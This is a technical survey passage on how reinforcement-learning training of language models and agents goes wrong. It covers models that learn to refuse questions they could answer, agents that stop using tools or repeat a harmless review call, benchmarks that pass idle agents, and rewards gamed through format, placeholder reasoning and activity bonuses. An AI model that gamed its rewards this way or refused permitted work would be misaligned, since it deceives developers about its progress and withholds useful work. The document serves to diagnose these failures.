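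In one simulation, the model could answer the easy half of the questions with 90% accuracy and the hard half with 20%, and a wrong answer scored −4.5. Answering an easy question earned an average reward of +0.45, and answering a hard one earned −3.4. The right policy was to answer only the easy half, as far as the model could recognise it. Given the clearest of three signals of whether a question was easy, an ideal policy would have answered 46.9% of questions, but the trained policy answered none.

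Che and colleagues call the resulting reward curve a collapse law. Once answers are rare, v falls at a rate roughly proportional to P, and each fall in v reduces P by an amount proportional to P. P therefore falls at a rate proportional to P², which gives a curve like 1/t, where t is training time. The full result includes logarithmic corrections. The mean reward is negative and proportional to P, so it rises toward zero as P falls, and its magnitude also shrinks like 1/t. The reward improves quickly, then more slowly, much as it would in a healthy run.

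GRPO adds another distortion when answers are so rare that a group of G episodes contains at most one. All the other rewards are 0, so the lone answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty w. If q is the probability that the answer is right, the average push toward answering is proportional to 2q − 1, as if a wrong answer cost exactly 1. A developer might set w to 4.5 so that the model answers only when it is at least 82% sure, but while answers are this rare, GRPO trains it to answer from 50%. On questions where the model's confidence is between 50% and 82%, it ends up answering about once per group, so the group size rather than the penalty determines how often it abstains.

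Resampling does not solve the problem. A common filter discards groups whose rewards are all equal and draws new ones, but Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the average push per sampled episode unchanged.

The researchers tested the collapse on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. The model's first token had to be one of two, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. To rule out division by the standard deviation as the cause, they used an estimator that omits it. For 500 test questions that the 1.5B model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three seeds. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

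A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept their KL penalty. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three seeds, which supports the claim that the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The single 7B run also collapsed within ten steps, and its answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, when the median returned to 1.0, although the mean reached only 0.65. The theory allows for such recoveries, but their timing is very sensitive to the details of the run, and few developers would continue a collapsed run for 6,000 steps.

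The proposed fix removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. It receives a reward of 1 − (Y − c)² for the confidence report, where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a separate reward α for correctness. After training, a rule suppresses answers whose confidence is below the threshold. The confidence report has no equivalent of the factor P(1 − P), because the model produces one for every question.

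The correctness reward is essential because a model could game the confidence score if that were the only reward. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.79 on average. If it deliberately answered wrongly and reported 0, it would score a perfect 1. Che and colleagues show that any α above 1 removes this incentive, and they used α = 2. Across three seeds of a 1.5B model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. One 7B run ended with 98% of questions answered and 94% accuracy.

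Their experiments are narrower than the proposal. They used a small trained component to read confidence from the model's internal state, rather than having the model state a number, and they chose training mixtures on which answering every question would lose points. They did not test refusals in free text, where there is no fixed place at which the model decides whether to answer. Models trained with TruthRL or the method of Pan and colleagues did not stop answering. Che and colleagues suggest that the training data for those two methods may not have met the first condition. Both methods also set the penalty at 1, so GRPO's distortion of the threshold did not affect them.

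### Agents that stop working

An agent has more ways of doing nothing useful than a model that only answers questions. It can answer without using its tools, or fill the episode with actions that change nothing. Both have happened in training, the first when developers penalised tool calls and the second when one tool carried no risk.

A small penalty per call should not stop a well-informed agent from using its tools. In the server example, a repair is worth 1.5 more than a wrong fix, so a call with a penalty of 0.02 is worth making if it raises the chance of success by more than about 1.3 percentage points. Yet in *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that tool use almost disappeared under OTC-PO, a 2025 method that rewards agents for making fewer calls. They reimplemented it as a baseline and trained Qwen3.5 models to answer questions by searching the web, reading pages and files,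 and running code. At 27 billion parameters, the average fell to 0.01 calls per episode after step 300. A longer, 1,000-step run also ended with no calls, and success on the training tasks fell as tool use declined.

OTC-PO compares each episode with the correct episode in its group that used the fewest tool calls, so the standard changes as the model does. If one episode happens to get the right answer from memory, the standard for that group becomes zero calls. The 4B and 9B models did not collapse in this way, but the 27B runs also used a higher learning rate, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

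Before the collapse, the method appeared to work. An earlier checkpoint of the 27B model answered 52.1% of questions on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with 5.57 calls per question on average. The untrained model had answered 51.3% with 10.66. For part of the run, then, the falling number of calls was an improvement.

CARE-PO, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, sets a budget of calls for each task before training and keeps it fixed. Another model estimates the budget from a successful example and lists the evidence that the task requires. The reward is then

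value × [1 + 0.5·tanh(γ(1 − u))]

where the value is 1 for a correct answer and γ controls how strongly the reward depends on the cost u. This cost is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the evidence that the agent did not find. Repeated calls count twice. An agent that answers correctly without any calls has used no budget but found no evidence, so u = 1 and its reward is 1. If it finds all the evidence with half the budget, u = 0.5 and, with γ = 1, its reward is about 1.23. A wrong answer earns a little credit for evidence found, but a wrong answer without any calls earns nothing.

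The method also adds one successful example to every group of eight episodes. If all eight episodes fail without making a call, GRPO would normally give each an advantage of zero. With the example included, each failed episode has an advantage of about −0.35, so the update makes that behaviour less likely.

The CARE-PO runs did not collapse at any size. In the last fifth of training, between 0.28% and 2.22% of episodes contained no tool calls. The comparison does not show which part of the method prevented the collapse. Ye and colleagues did not test the 27B model without the added example. They did remove the penalty for missing evidence at 9B, and the agent then made slightly more calls (4.00 instead of 3.42) with almost the same success rate, so the penalty was not what kept the agent using its tools at that size.

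The second form of inaction appears in *Learning to Present*, in which Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model to make slide presentations. The model had 14 tools for research, planning, writing and editing slides, and checking the result. The reward for each step was the change in the presentation's quality score, plus 0.01 if the tool call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. Finishing the presentation earned a further 0.1. They trained on examples from 48 business briefs, using GRPO with groups of two and no KL penalty.

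After 200 training steps, the agent completed 95.8% of its test presentations, up from 70.8% before training. After 1,000 steps, it completed none. It called `review_deck` on all 35 turns and created no slides, for a total reward of 0.35. This tool reports the state of the presentation and always succeeds, even if there is nothing to review.

Repeating the review call was far from the best way to earn reward. The trained agent's average quality score at step 200 was 0.724, about twice what 35 reviews earn, and the bonuses for successful calls and for finishing would be added to that. But making a slide can fail, and in GRPO training a failed call scored −1. The highest logged reward late in training was 0.000, which Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute to review calls. This suggests that the 0.01 bonus was not necessary for the collapse. A reliable score of zero was already better than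 risking −1, and with groups of two, GRPO preserves only which episode scored higher, not by how much.

They blame the combination of the missing KL penalty, the bonus and the small groups, but no further run tests their effects separately. The analysis by Che and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a KL penalty alone would have brought the agent back to using other tools once it had almost stopped choosing them.

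### Environments that already pay for inaction

Even without a penalty for failure, a reward can favour inaction if its success check accepts an untouched environment. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. The scorer compares the final database with the correct one and sometimes checks whether the agent's replies contain certain text.

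Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is then an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent succeeds on 38% of the Airline tasks and 6% of the Retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on Airline. The idle agent behaves the same way every time, so it still scores 38% under a stricter measure that requires success on every repeated attempt.

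The scorer does detect some errors. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, replayed altered versions of recorded tau-bench episodes through it. A successful episode scored 1, but the same episode scored 0 after they corrupted one change to the database. An episode with a wrong answer also scored 0. But when the correct result of a task is no change, the final state is the same whether the agent considered the request and refused it or never read it.

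If a developer trained on the Airline tasks with the same scorer, a model scoring 35% could gain three percentage points by ignoring every customer, even though it would then fail the tasks that require a change. Zhu and colleagues found a related flaw in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, whose language-model judge accepted an empty reply on tasks with no valid answer.

### When declining is correct

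Designers often want an agent to refuse, so training it to attempt every task would also be a mistake. An airline agent should not refund a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that has no idea what is wrong with a server should probably leave it alone. If a wrong fix actually does half as much harm as a correct one does good, and the reward's charge for tool calls matches their actual cost, then stopping when p is below 0.4 serves the company's interests.

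An agent that abstains well declines tasks that it cannot or should not complete and attempts the others. Two standard measures of this are abstention precision, the share of refusals that were warranted, and abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. A model that refuses everything has perfect recall, so scoring on recall alone would reward refusing everything. Pan and colleagues found a milder form of this over-refusal in a Llama model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On one test set, the model had high recall but low precision, and its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with more than 87% for the other methods.

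A developer can also make the model attempt the tasks it declined, as Che and colleagues did. Success on 94% to 97% of them is clear evidence that the refusals were unjustified. A low success rate is harder to interpret early in training, because the model may still be able to learn tasks it can't do yet.

The record of an agent's episode is often enough to distinguish a justified refusal from idleness. To refuse justifiably in tau-bench, an agent must look up the ticket, compare it with the policy and tell the customer why it cannot help, while an idle agent does none of this. The two are indistinguishable only if the scorer checks nothing but the final database.

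Che and colleagues' collapsed models fit the definition of specification gaming less well. Refusing every question scores 0, which is better than the model's initial negative average but worse than it would score by answering the questions it knows. In that respect, the collapsed models resemble the slide agent and the agents in Wang's Dark Room experiments.

### How inaction appears in the metrics

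The most visible sign is a reward that rises and then levels off near the value of doing nothing. A developer can measure this value before training by running an agent that stops at once, or one that repeats the safest available action. It is +0.10 for the server agent and 0 for question answering with free abstention. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the score of such trivial agents, and developers can also plot it as a line on a training chart. If the reward curve settles on that line, the agent may have learned to do nothing, even if the reward rose steadily until then.

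The slide agent's training log shows the pattern in detail.

| Training steps | Mean reward | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | −1.188 | −0.750 |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | −1.063 | −0.250 |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | −0.875 | −0.188 |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | −0.688 | 0.000 |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | −0.313 | 0.000 |
| 500 onward | −0.08 to −0.13 | −0.375 | 0.000 |

The agent performed best around step 200, when its mean reward was about −0.6. By step 300 the reward had improved greatly but the agent completed no presentations, so a developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest reward would have chosen one that makes no slides.

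Reward variance shrinks as episodes become alike, but in this run it shrank too late to serve as a warning. The gap between the lowest and highest reward was about 0.69 just after both step 200 and step 300, and narrowed only later. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam first took the wide spread at step 300 as a sign of healthy variety. When they tested the checkpoint, they found two productive actions followed by 33 turns in the review loop, and concluded that the spread came from the original model's leftover behaviour.

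OTC-PO's tool calls fell almost to zero, whereas the slide agent used every turn it had but called only one tool. Counting calls by tool would reveal both patterns. A fall in calls is still ambiguous without a measure of success, because calls also fell early in training in the healthy CARE-PO runs. In those runs they levelled off well above zero, at about three per episode in the 1,000-step run, and success on the training tasks did not decline.

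## Collecting credit for format and activity

An agent can avoid losing reward by staying idle. It can also gain reward without completing its task, by producing output in the right format or repeating steps that the designer considered useful. Both behaviors can raise the specified reward without the agent solving more tasks.

### Why designers reward format

A scoring program has to find an answer before it can check it. For mathematics problems, *DeepSeek-R1* required the final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that a fixed rule could compare it with the known solution. Agents must also follow a format at every step, because a tool call with a syntax error does not run. An untrained model often gets the format wrong, and the checker then scores some correct answers as failures. A separate reward for format teaches the model to write answers that the checker can parse.

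DeepSeek-AI added this reward to the accuracy reward, and other researchers soon did the same. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, adapted the design to logic puzzles. A few months later, *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) applied the plain sum, r = r_fmt + r_acc, to a model that compares images, videos and written answers.

When a reward is the sum of several parts, the total does not show which part has changed. In the following invented run, the model gets 1 point for correct format and 1 point for a correct answer.

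| Training step | Correct format | Correct answer | Mean total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 0.30 |
| 50 | 60% | 10% | 0.70 |
| 100 | 95% | 10% | 1.05 |
| 300 | 99% | 10% | 1.09 |

The total more than triples, and the whole increase comes from format. Plotting the two parts separately would make this obvious. *What Broke & Why* mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends checking the reward's components first whenever reward rises and evaluation scores drop.

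### Why models learn format first

Format rules are the same for every task, regardless of difficulty, and the training code checks them in every episode. Suppose a model solves 5% of its tasks and formats half of its outputs correctly. Only about 34% of groups of eight will contain both a success and a failure, whereas more than 99% will contain both well-formed and malformed outputs. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which magnifies even a small credit for format when every attempt in the group fails.

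This influence fades as the model improves. Once 99% of outputs are well-formed, format varies in fewer than 8% of groups, and most of the remaining differences in reward come from the task. A format reward can therefore be a harmless first stage of training, as long as the model still solves some tasks when the stage ends.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) compared GRPO training that rewarded only format with training that rewarded correct answers. For the first 15 steps, the two models performed about equally well on both mathematics benchmarks, and the paper attributes roughly 85% of the overall improvement to this early phase. After that, the model trained on correct answers continued to improve, while the format-only model barely changed, even after 100 steps. It had learned how to present a solution, but a reward for format alone could not teach it to find better solutions.

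A model can also learn to satisfy a length reward before it gets much better at answering correctly. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) plots a run that combined rewards for correctness and length, using GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately. Correctness improved substantially only once the length reward was close to its maximum. When the researchers reduced the weight of rewards that the model had nearly satisfied, correctness began to rise earlier.

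### Satisfying the form without the content

The fullest list of format shortcuts comes from Xie and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. The model had to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its conclusion in another, and a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, checked this structure.

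Under the early rules, the model found several ways to avoid reasoning. It skipped the reasoning section and answered directly, or guessed repeatedly. It also filled the section with a copy of the question or a placeholder such as "thinking process here". Sometimes it put its reasoning inside the answer tags, or returned to the reasoning section after answering. It also added irrelevant nonsense to its answers.

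The list also includes a correct answer formatted in a way that prevented the program from extracting it. Xie and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but it looks more like an ordinary mistake because it would lose points under their final rules.

They responded by tightening the rules. Each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the reasoning had to be genuine, and the conclusion had to be readable. A regular expression can enforce the order of the tags, but it cannot recognise genuine reasoning and can at most reject evasions the designer has already seen, such as an empty section or a known placeholder. The final reward was as follows.

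| Output | Format score | Answer score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed, with no readable answer | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Well-formed, wrong answer | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Well-formed, correct answer | +1 | +2 | +3 |

A model that learns only the format raises its reward from −3 to −0.5, gaining 2.5 of the 6 available points without solving any puzzles. Guessing adds a little more. A puzzle with three inhabitants has eight possible answers, so a well-formed random guess earns about −0.06 on average, compared with about −0.47 for a puzzle with seven inhabitants. Guessing therefore earns much more than malformed output but far less than a correct solution, and the reward still favours reasoning if the model can sometimes produce a correct solution.

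The trained model did learn to solve the puzzles. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight inhabitants rose from 19% to 89%, although it had trained only on those with three to seven. This is good evidence that a large format reward need not prevent learning. Xie and colleagues make the stronger claim that their final rules are nearly unhackable, but a model may find evasions that the designers did not think to look for.

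Length is another formal property that a program can easily check. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, the task was to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters, and the reward was

−|20 − number of characters|

A coherent 25-character summary scores −5, while 20 random letters score a perfect 0, as do the first 20 characters of any sentence, even if they end mid-word. The reward does not depend on the post, so the obvious shortcut is to cut text to the right length.

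In the single run the post describes, the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, filled the 256-token limit with random numbers instead of finding this shortcut. If each output was about 256 characters long, as the post suggests, it scored about −236, so the model failed on the reward as written as well as on the task. This is closer to the breakdowns described earlier, though the post calls it reward hacking. The post does not explain why a model rewarded for brevity produced the longest output allowed.

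It is easier to explain why the model stayed there, since outputs of equal length had no advantage over one another. The reward and its standard deviation both flattened before the model had seen 1% of the dataset. Shorter outputs would have scored better, but the model had almost stopped producing them. The post's suggested remedies include a lower token limit, which would make 20 coherent characters easier to reach.

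### Bonuses for activity

Credit for format stops growing once the output is correctly formatted, but a bonus for activity may grow without limit if the agent can earn it again at every step.

In one example, two students trained a small controller for a course project to repair Python programs by choosing among eight actions, such as editing the code, writing a test, running the tests or ending the episode. A fixed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model wrote the code and the tests. The controller earned 1 point for ending the episode with all its visible tests passing. One version of the reward added eight smaller terms to encourage careful checking. It gave 0.02 for the first test run after an edit, 0.05 for each new valid test and 0.10 for a new test that caught a bug, and it subtracted points for repeated actions and redundant tests.

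With these extra terms, the controller passed none of the 29 held-out problems in any of five seeds. The table compares it with a controller whose reward had no checking bonuses but included a small penalty for tokens and test runs.

| | With a cost penalty | With checking bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out problems solved | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| Share of actions that ran tests | 8% | 31% |
| Share of actions that ended the episode | 19% | 4% |
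| Average episode length (limit 20) | 5.2 steps | 14.5 steps |

A controller that chose actions at random solved 48.3%, so the bonuses did more than slow learning. In four of the five seeds, the trained controller reached 80% to 90% on a subset of ten problems early in training, then fell to zero.

To earn the +1, the controller had to end the episode, after which it could collect no more bonuses. A new test that was valid and caught a bug could earn 0.15, so seven such tests would be worth more than a successful repair, before any penalties. The students had already noticed that the controller could collect the bonus for running tests repeatedly, and had limited that bonus to the first run after each edit. The collapse occurred anyway, probably because the other bonuses remained.

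The controller had only 6,729 parameters and learned from scratch, so the speed and completeness of its collapse may not carry over to language-model training. The evaluation was also deterministic. If the controller always took its most probable action, a modest change in probabilities that made testing the most likely choice could have reduced its success to zero. A language model that samples its actions would probably decline more gradually.

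The conflict between a repeatable bonus and a single final reward still arises when developers train the language model itself, because it depends on the reward, not on what the developer trains. The slide agent in the previous section was a language model, and it reviewed an empty presentation on every turn. The damage could also be worse. The students' language model was fixed, so it could still write good code after the controller collapsed, but training a model on a bad reward changes the parameters that produce its code.

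*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using rewards for individual reasoning steps, as judged by a second model. The trained models began to write nonsense or unnecessary steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites several studies in which the added steps were correct but did not improve the final answers. Such steps are harder to detect than nonsense because checking each one reveals no error.

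### A grader that overlooked malformed tool calls

Removing credit for format carries the opposite risk, that a grader can give full reward to badly malformed output, leaving the agent little reason to correct it. This happened in a much larger run in *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3.5-27B on several kinds of agent task. One kind, Claw-Anything, simulates office work with email, calendars and documents. Its reward combined automatic checks with another language model's judgement, and any score of 0.70 or more became a full reward of 1.

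At step 93, one episode received the full reward although the parser had rejected 90 tool calls over 144 turns. Two steps later, the parser was rejecting calls in all 256 Claw-Anything training episodes, on 94.3% of their turns. The reward then collapsed. In one failed episode, the model received no reward after spending 130 turns trying one incorrect tag after another, even though the parser's error message showed the correct one.

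Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a judge that penalised invalid calls too lightly. The threshold may have contributed, because it erases any deduction that leaves the score at 0.70 or above. An episode with a few malformed calls could then earn as much as a clean one.

They changed the grading so that only successful calls counted toward completion, and they had to restart the run three times.

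| Collapse ended at | Restarted from | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Step 97 | Step 70 | Each format error costs 0.1, with a minimum reward of zero |
| Step 146 | Step 130 | At most 50 turns instead of 150, and half as many tokens |
| Step 187 | Step 170 | The first malformed call ends the episode with zero reward |

After the third restart, training remained stable until at least step 270. The first penalty would have reduced the reward for the episode with 90 rejections to zero, but it was milder in less extreme cases. An episode with two errors could still earn 0.8, and training would have reinforced it if the others in its group had made three errors each. The final rule prevents this. However, each restart kept the earlier changes and began from a different checkpoint, so it is unclear whether the final rule would have been enough on its own.

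Task scheduling may also have contributed, along with lenient grading. In a second stage of training, with the stricter rules in place, the researchers compared two task schedules. When they alternated between task types from one update to the next, tool use failed again and the Claw-Anything reward fell to zero by step 25. When every update included all the task types, the reward remained stable. The researchers suggest that three updates in a row on other tasks changed the model's tool-use habits before it returned to office work.

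### Whether format rewards improve reasoning

Rewarding a model for format may improve more than readability. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several rewards that had little or no connection to correct answers, and the model's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose considerably. The table combines figures from Lyu's *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) and from *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checks.

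| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 points |
| Random | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 points |

The format reward produced almost half the gain of the real reward. But the random reward produced a larger gain than the format reward, even though it contained no information about format or correctness. The format result is therefore weak evidence that learning to present an answer makes a model reason better, and any explanation of it should also account for the gain from the random reward.

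The gains also depended on the model and the test. According to *Checking the Checkers*, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and even Qwen's improvement largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

One explanation is that training amplified something the model could already do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code. Xie and colleagues had found this habit difficult to remove when it conflicted with their format. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability, favoured writing code even when the rewards were random.

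Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the role of the algorithm. A random reward is independent of what the model writes, so the pushes on its parameters should cancel on average:

E[A · ∇log π] = E[A] · E[∇log π] = 0

where A is the advantage and ∇log π is the direction that makes an episode more probable. Accuracy should then stay roughly flat. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it did so under two algorithms that follow this gradient closely, RLOO and REBEL. Under GRPO, accuracy rose considerably with one seed and fell with another. In a simple choice between two equally good options, GRPO also drifted toward whichever was more probable at the start. These results support the idea that the algorithm can amplify existing habits, and they also mean that a gain from a single seed may be partly luck.

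A second explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends this explanation, proposing that random and format-only rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

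*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This reduces the concern about those datasets but does not address whether the model had memorised MATH-500. The paper argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's outputs. *Checking the Checkers* summarises another line of criticism, which holds that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that the gains also occur in capable models outside the Qwen family.

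*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The result differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper suggests that the instruction elicits useful behaviour, such as setting out steps and stating a final answer, which some of the random updates then reinforce. The studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping, and the dispute remains open.

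There is a simpler way for a format reward to raise a score. A program that finds answers only in a certain place measures two things at once:

measured accuracy = P(readable) × P(correct, given readable)

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct throughout training. If the share of answers that the grading program can read rises from 60% to 98%, measured accuracy rises from 30% to 49%, even though the answers are no better.

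Lyu measured this effect in four published pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair a starting model and a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. He tested them on three sets of multiple-choice questions from outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points when scored with programs that mostly looked for an answer in a box, but 4.0 points when Lyu scored the same outputs with a program that also accepted answers stated in the text. Across all the comparisons, format accounted for 82% of the reported improvement. The share was 77% in an independent check that used language models to read a sample of the outputs.

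Before training, the models usually stated their answers in an ordinary sentence. Among outputs with an answer that Lyu's program could read, 26.6% contained a box before training and 58.3% did after. Prompting the models to box their answers only slightly reduced the share of the gain due to format, to 79%.

This effect probably cannot explain all the gains on MATH-500. In Lyu's experiments, 96% to 97% of the readable outputs on that benchmark and another set of mathematics problems already contained a box before training, so adding one could gain little. Better extraction could account for the 13.8 points from the format reward only if the starting model boxed its answers much less often under Shao and colleagues' prompt.

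A model's score can also rise because it states an answer more often. In a pilot with a different prompt, one of the starting models gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, and format accounted for only 31% of the reported gain on one benchmark. Most of the rest came from the trained model finishing with an answer more often. Finishing with an answer and using correct syntax in a tool call are both useful in practice, but neither is evidence of better reasoning.

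The 82% figure also may not apply to larger models. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, trained with a different method, format accounted for about 2% of the gain (95% confidence interval: −18.5% to 19.9%). The starting model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked, and the trained model rarely did so without being asked. With only one such pair, Lyu cannot tell whether the difference comes from size, training method or starting model.

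## KL divergence: what drift from the starting model shows and hides

Developers often check KL divergence when they suspect gaming, and many penalize it to prevent gaming. How well either works depends on why the model has moved away from its starting point and on how the code estimates the divergence.

### From single tokens to whole episodes

For a prompt x, the KL divergence from the policy π to the reference model π_ref is

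D(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

where the average runs over outputs y sampled from the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the policy now always gives an answer that the reference model gave half the time, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The log-probability of an episode is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence of an episode is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Only tokens the model wrote contribute, because tool-call results come from the environment and are equally probable under both models.

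Some software reports KL summed over a response's tokens and some reports the average per token, which makes published values hard to compare. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for its TRL library recommends keeping the KL between 0 and 10. The FAQ's example settings allow at most 32 new tokens, so 10 nats over a response of that length would be about 0.31 per token. A configuration for reasoning models in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* allows 32,768 tokens, and at that length 10 nats would be about 0.0003 per token.

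### Estimating the divergence from samples

An exact calculation would have to cover every possible output, so training code estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators. With r = π_ref/π for the sampled token, they are

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½(log r)²

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

Suppose the policy chooses token A with probability 0.8 and token B with probability 0.2, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The true divergence is 0.193 nats.

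| Sampled token | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |

k1 is correct on average, but it is negative whenever the policy samples B. k2 is never negative, but here its average is about 11% too low. k3 is never negative, and it is correct on average because the added term r − 1 averages to zero over the policy's samples.

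The choice of estimator matters most when the two models are close. In Schulman's test with two normal distributions and a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At a true divergence of 0.5, k1 was only slightly noisier than the other two, but k2 had a bias of 25%.

An estimator can give the right KL value but the wrong gradient. If the code adds k1 to the loss and differentiates it, the gradient is zero on average, so the penalty only adds noise. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of a different quantity, the divergence from the reference model to the policy. Differentiating k2 gives the intended gradient, even though its value is biased. These results assume that the samples come from the current policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that incorrect gradient estimators have spread to widely used public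 libraries. A KL coefficient in a configuration file therefore does not guarantee that the run applied the intended penalty.

### The penalty, and why many recipes omit it

With a KL penalty, training maximises

E[reward] − β·D(π ‖ π_ref)

where the coefficient β sets the price of drift. The policy that maximises this is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(reward/β)

so a reward advantage of Δ multiplies the odds of an output by exp(Δ/β). At β = 0.04, an advantage of 0.1 makes an output about 12 times as likely relative to its alternatives. At β = 1, it makes it only about 1.1 times as likely.

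*Lecture 10* of Lambert's post-training course describes how practice has changed. The first project to fine-tune language models on human preferences set a target KL and adjusted the penalty weight β by up to 2% at a time to stay near it. Later recipes used a small constant β, such as the 0.001 in Hugging Face's reasoning configuration, and many recent ones have no KL penalty.

The developers of GLM-5, a 2026 model, removed the KL penalty to speed up improvement. Lambert and his colleagues tested the trade-off in TMax, their recipe for agents that work in a terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on no penalty (β = 0). Lambert also argues that long agent runs mostly fail because the version of the model that generates the episodes differs from the version that the optimiser is updating, which a penalty on distance from the starting model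 does not address. In the TMax runs, instability grew beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning* also warns that the penalty can become the main training signal when rewards vanish.

It is hard to say how common the penalty still is, partly because developers have not published the relevant details for most commercial models. Lambert lists Kimi among the model families trained without a KL penalty, while the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts it among those trained with a KL penalty or an equivalent per-token term. UK AISI's broader wording may explain the difference.

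Developers can log the KL divergence without penalising it, as long as they keep a copy of the reference model. Lambert gives an example in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained with GRPO for about a million episodes, with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0. The reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert calls healthy.

### Drift as ordinary learning

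Any improvement requires some drift. For an agent that raises its success rate from 10% to 60%, the smallest possible divergence is

0.6·ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.9) ≈ 0.75 nats

and the actual value is usually higher, because training also changes wording and other habits that have no effect on success.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep this extra movement small. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, training on a model's own samples favours those closest to the starting model. They also found that the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task's data, closely predicts how much the model forgets of its earlier skills (R² = 0.96). A high KL may therefore be a useful warning of forgetting even in a run with no gaming.

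### Drift to where the reward is wrong

Drift does harm when it takes the policy to outputs that the written reward scores wrongly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for learned reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used the labels to train and test proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and scored it with both the proxy and the gold model.

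The proxy's score continued to climb, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

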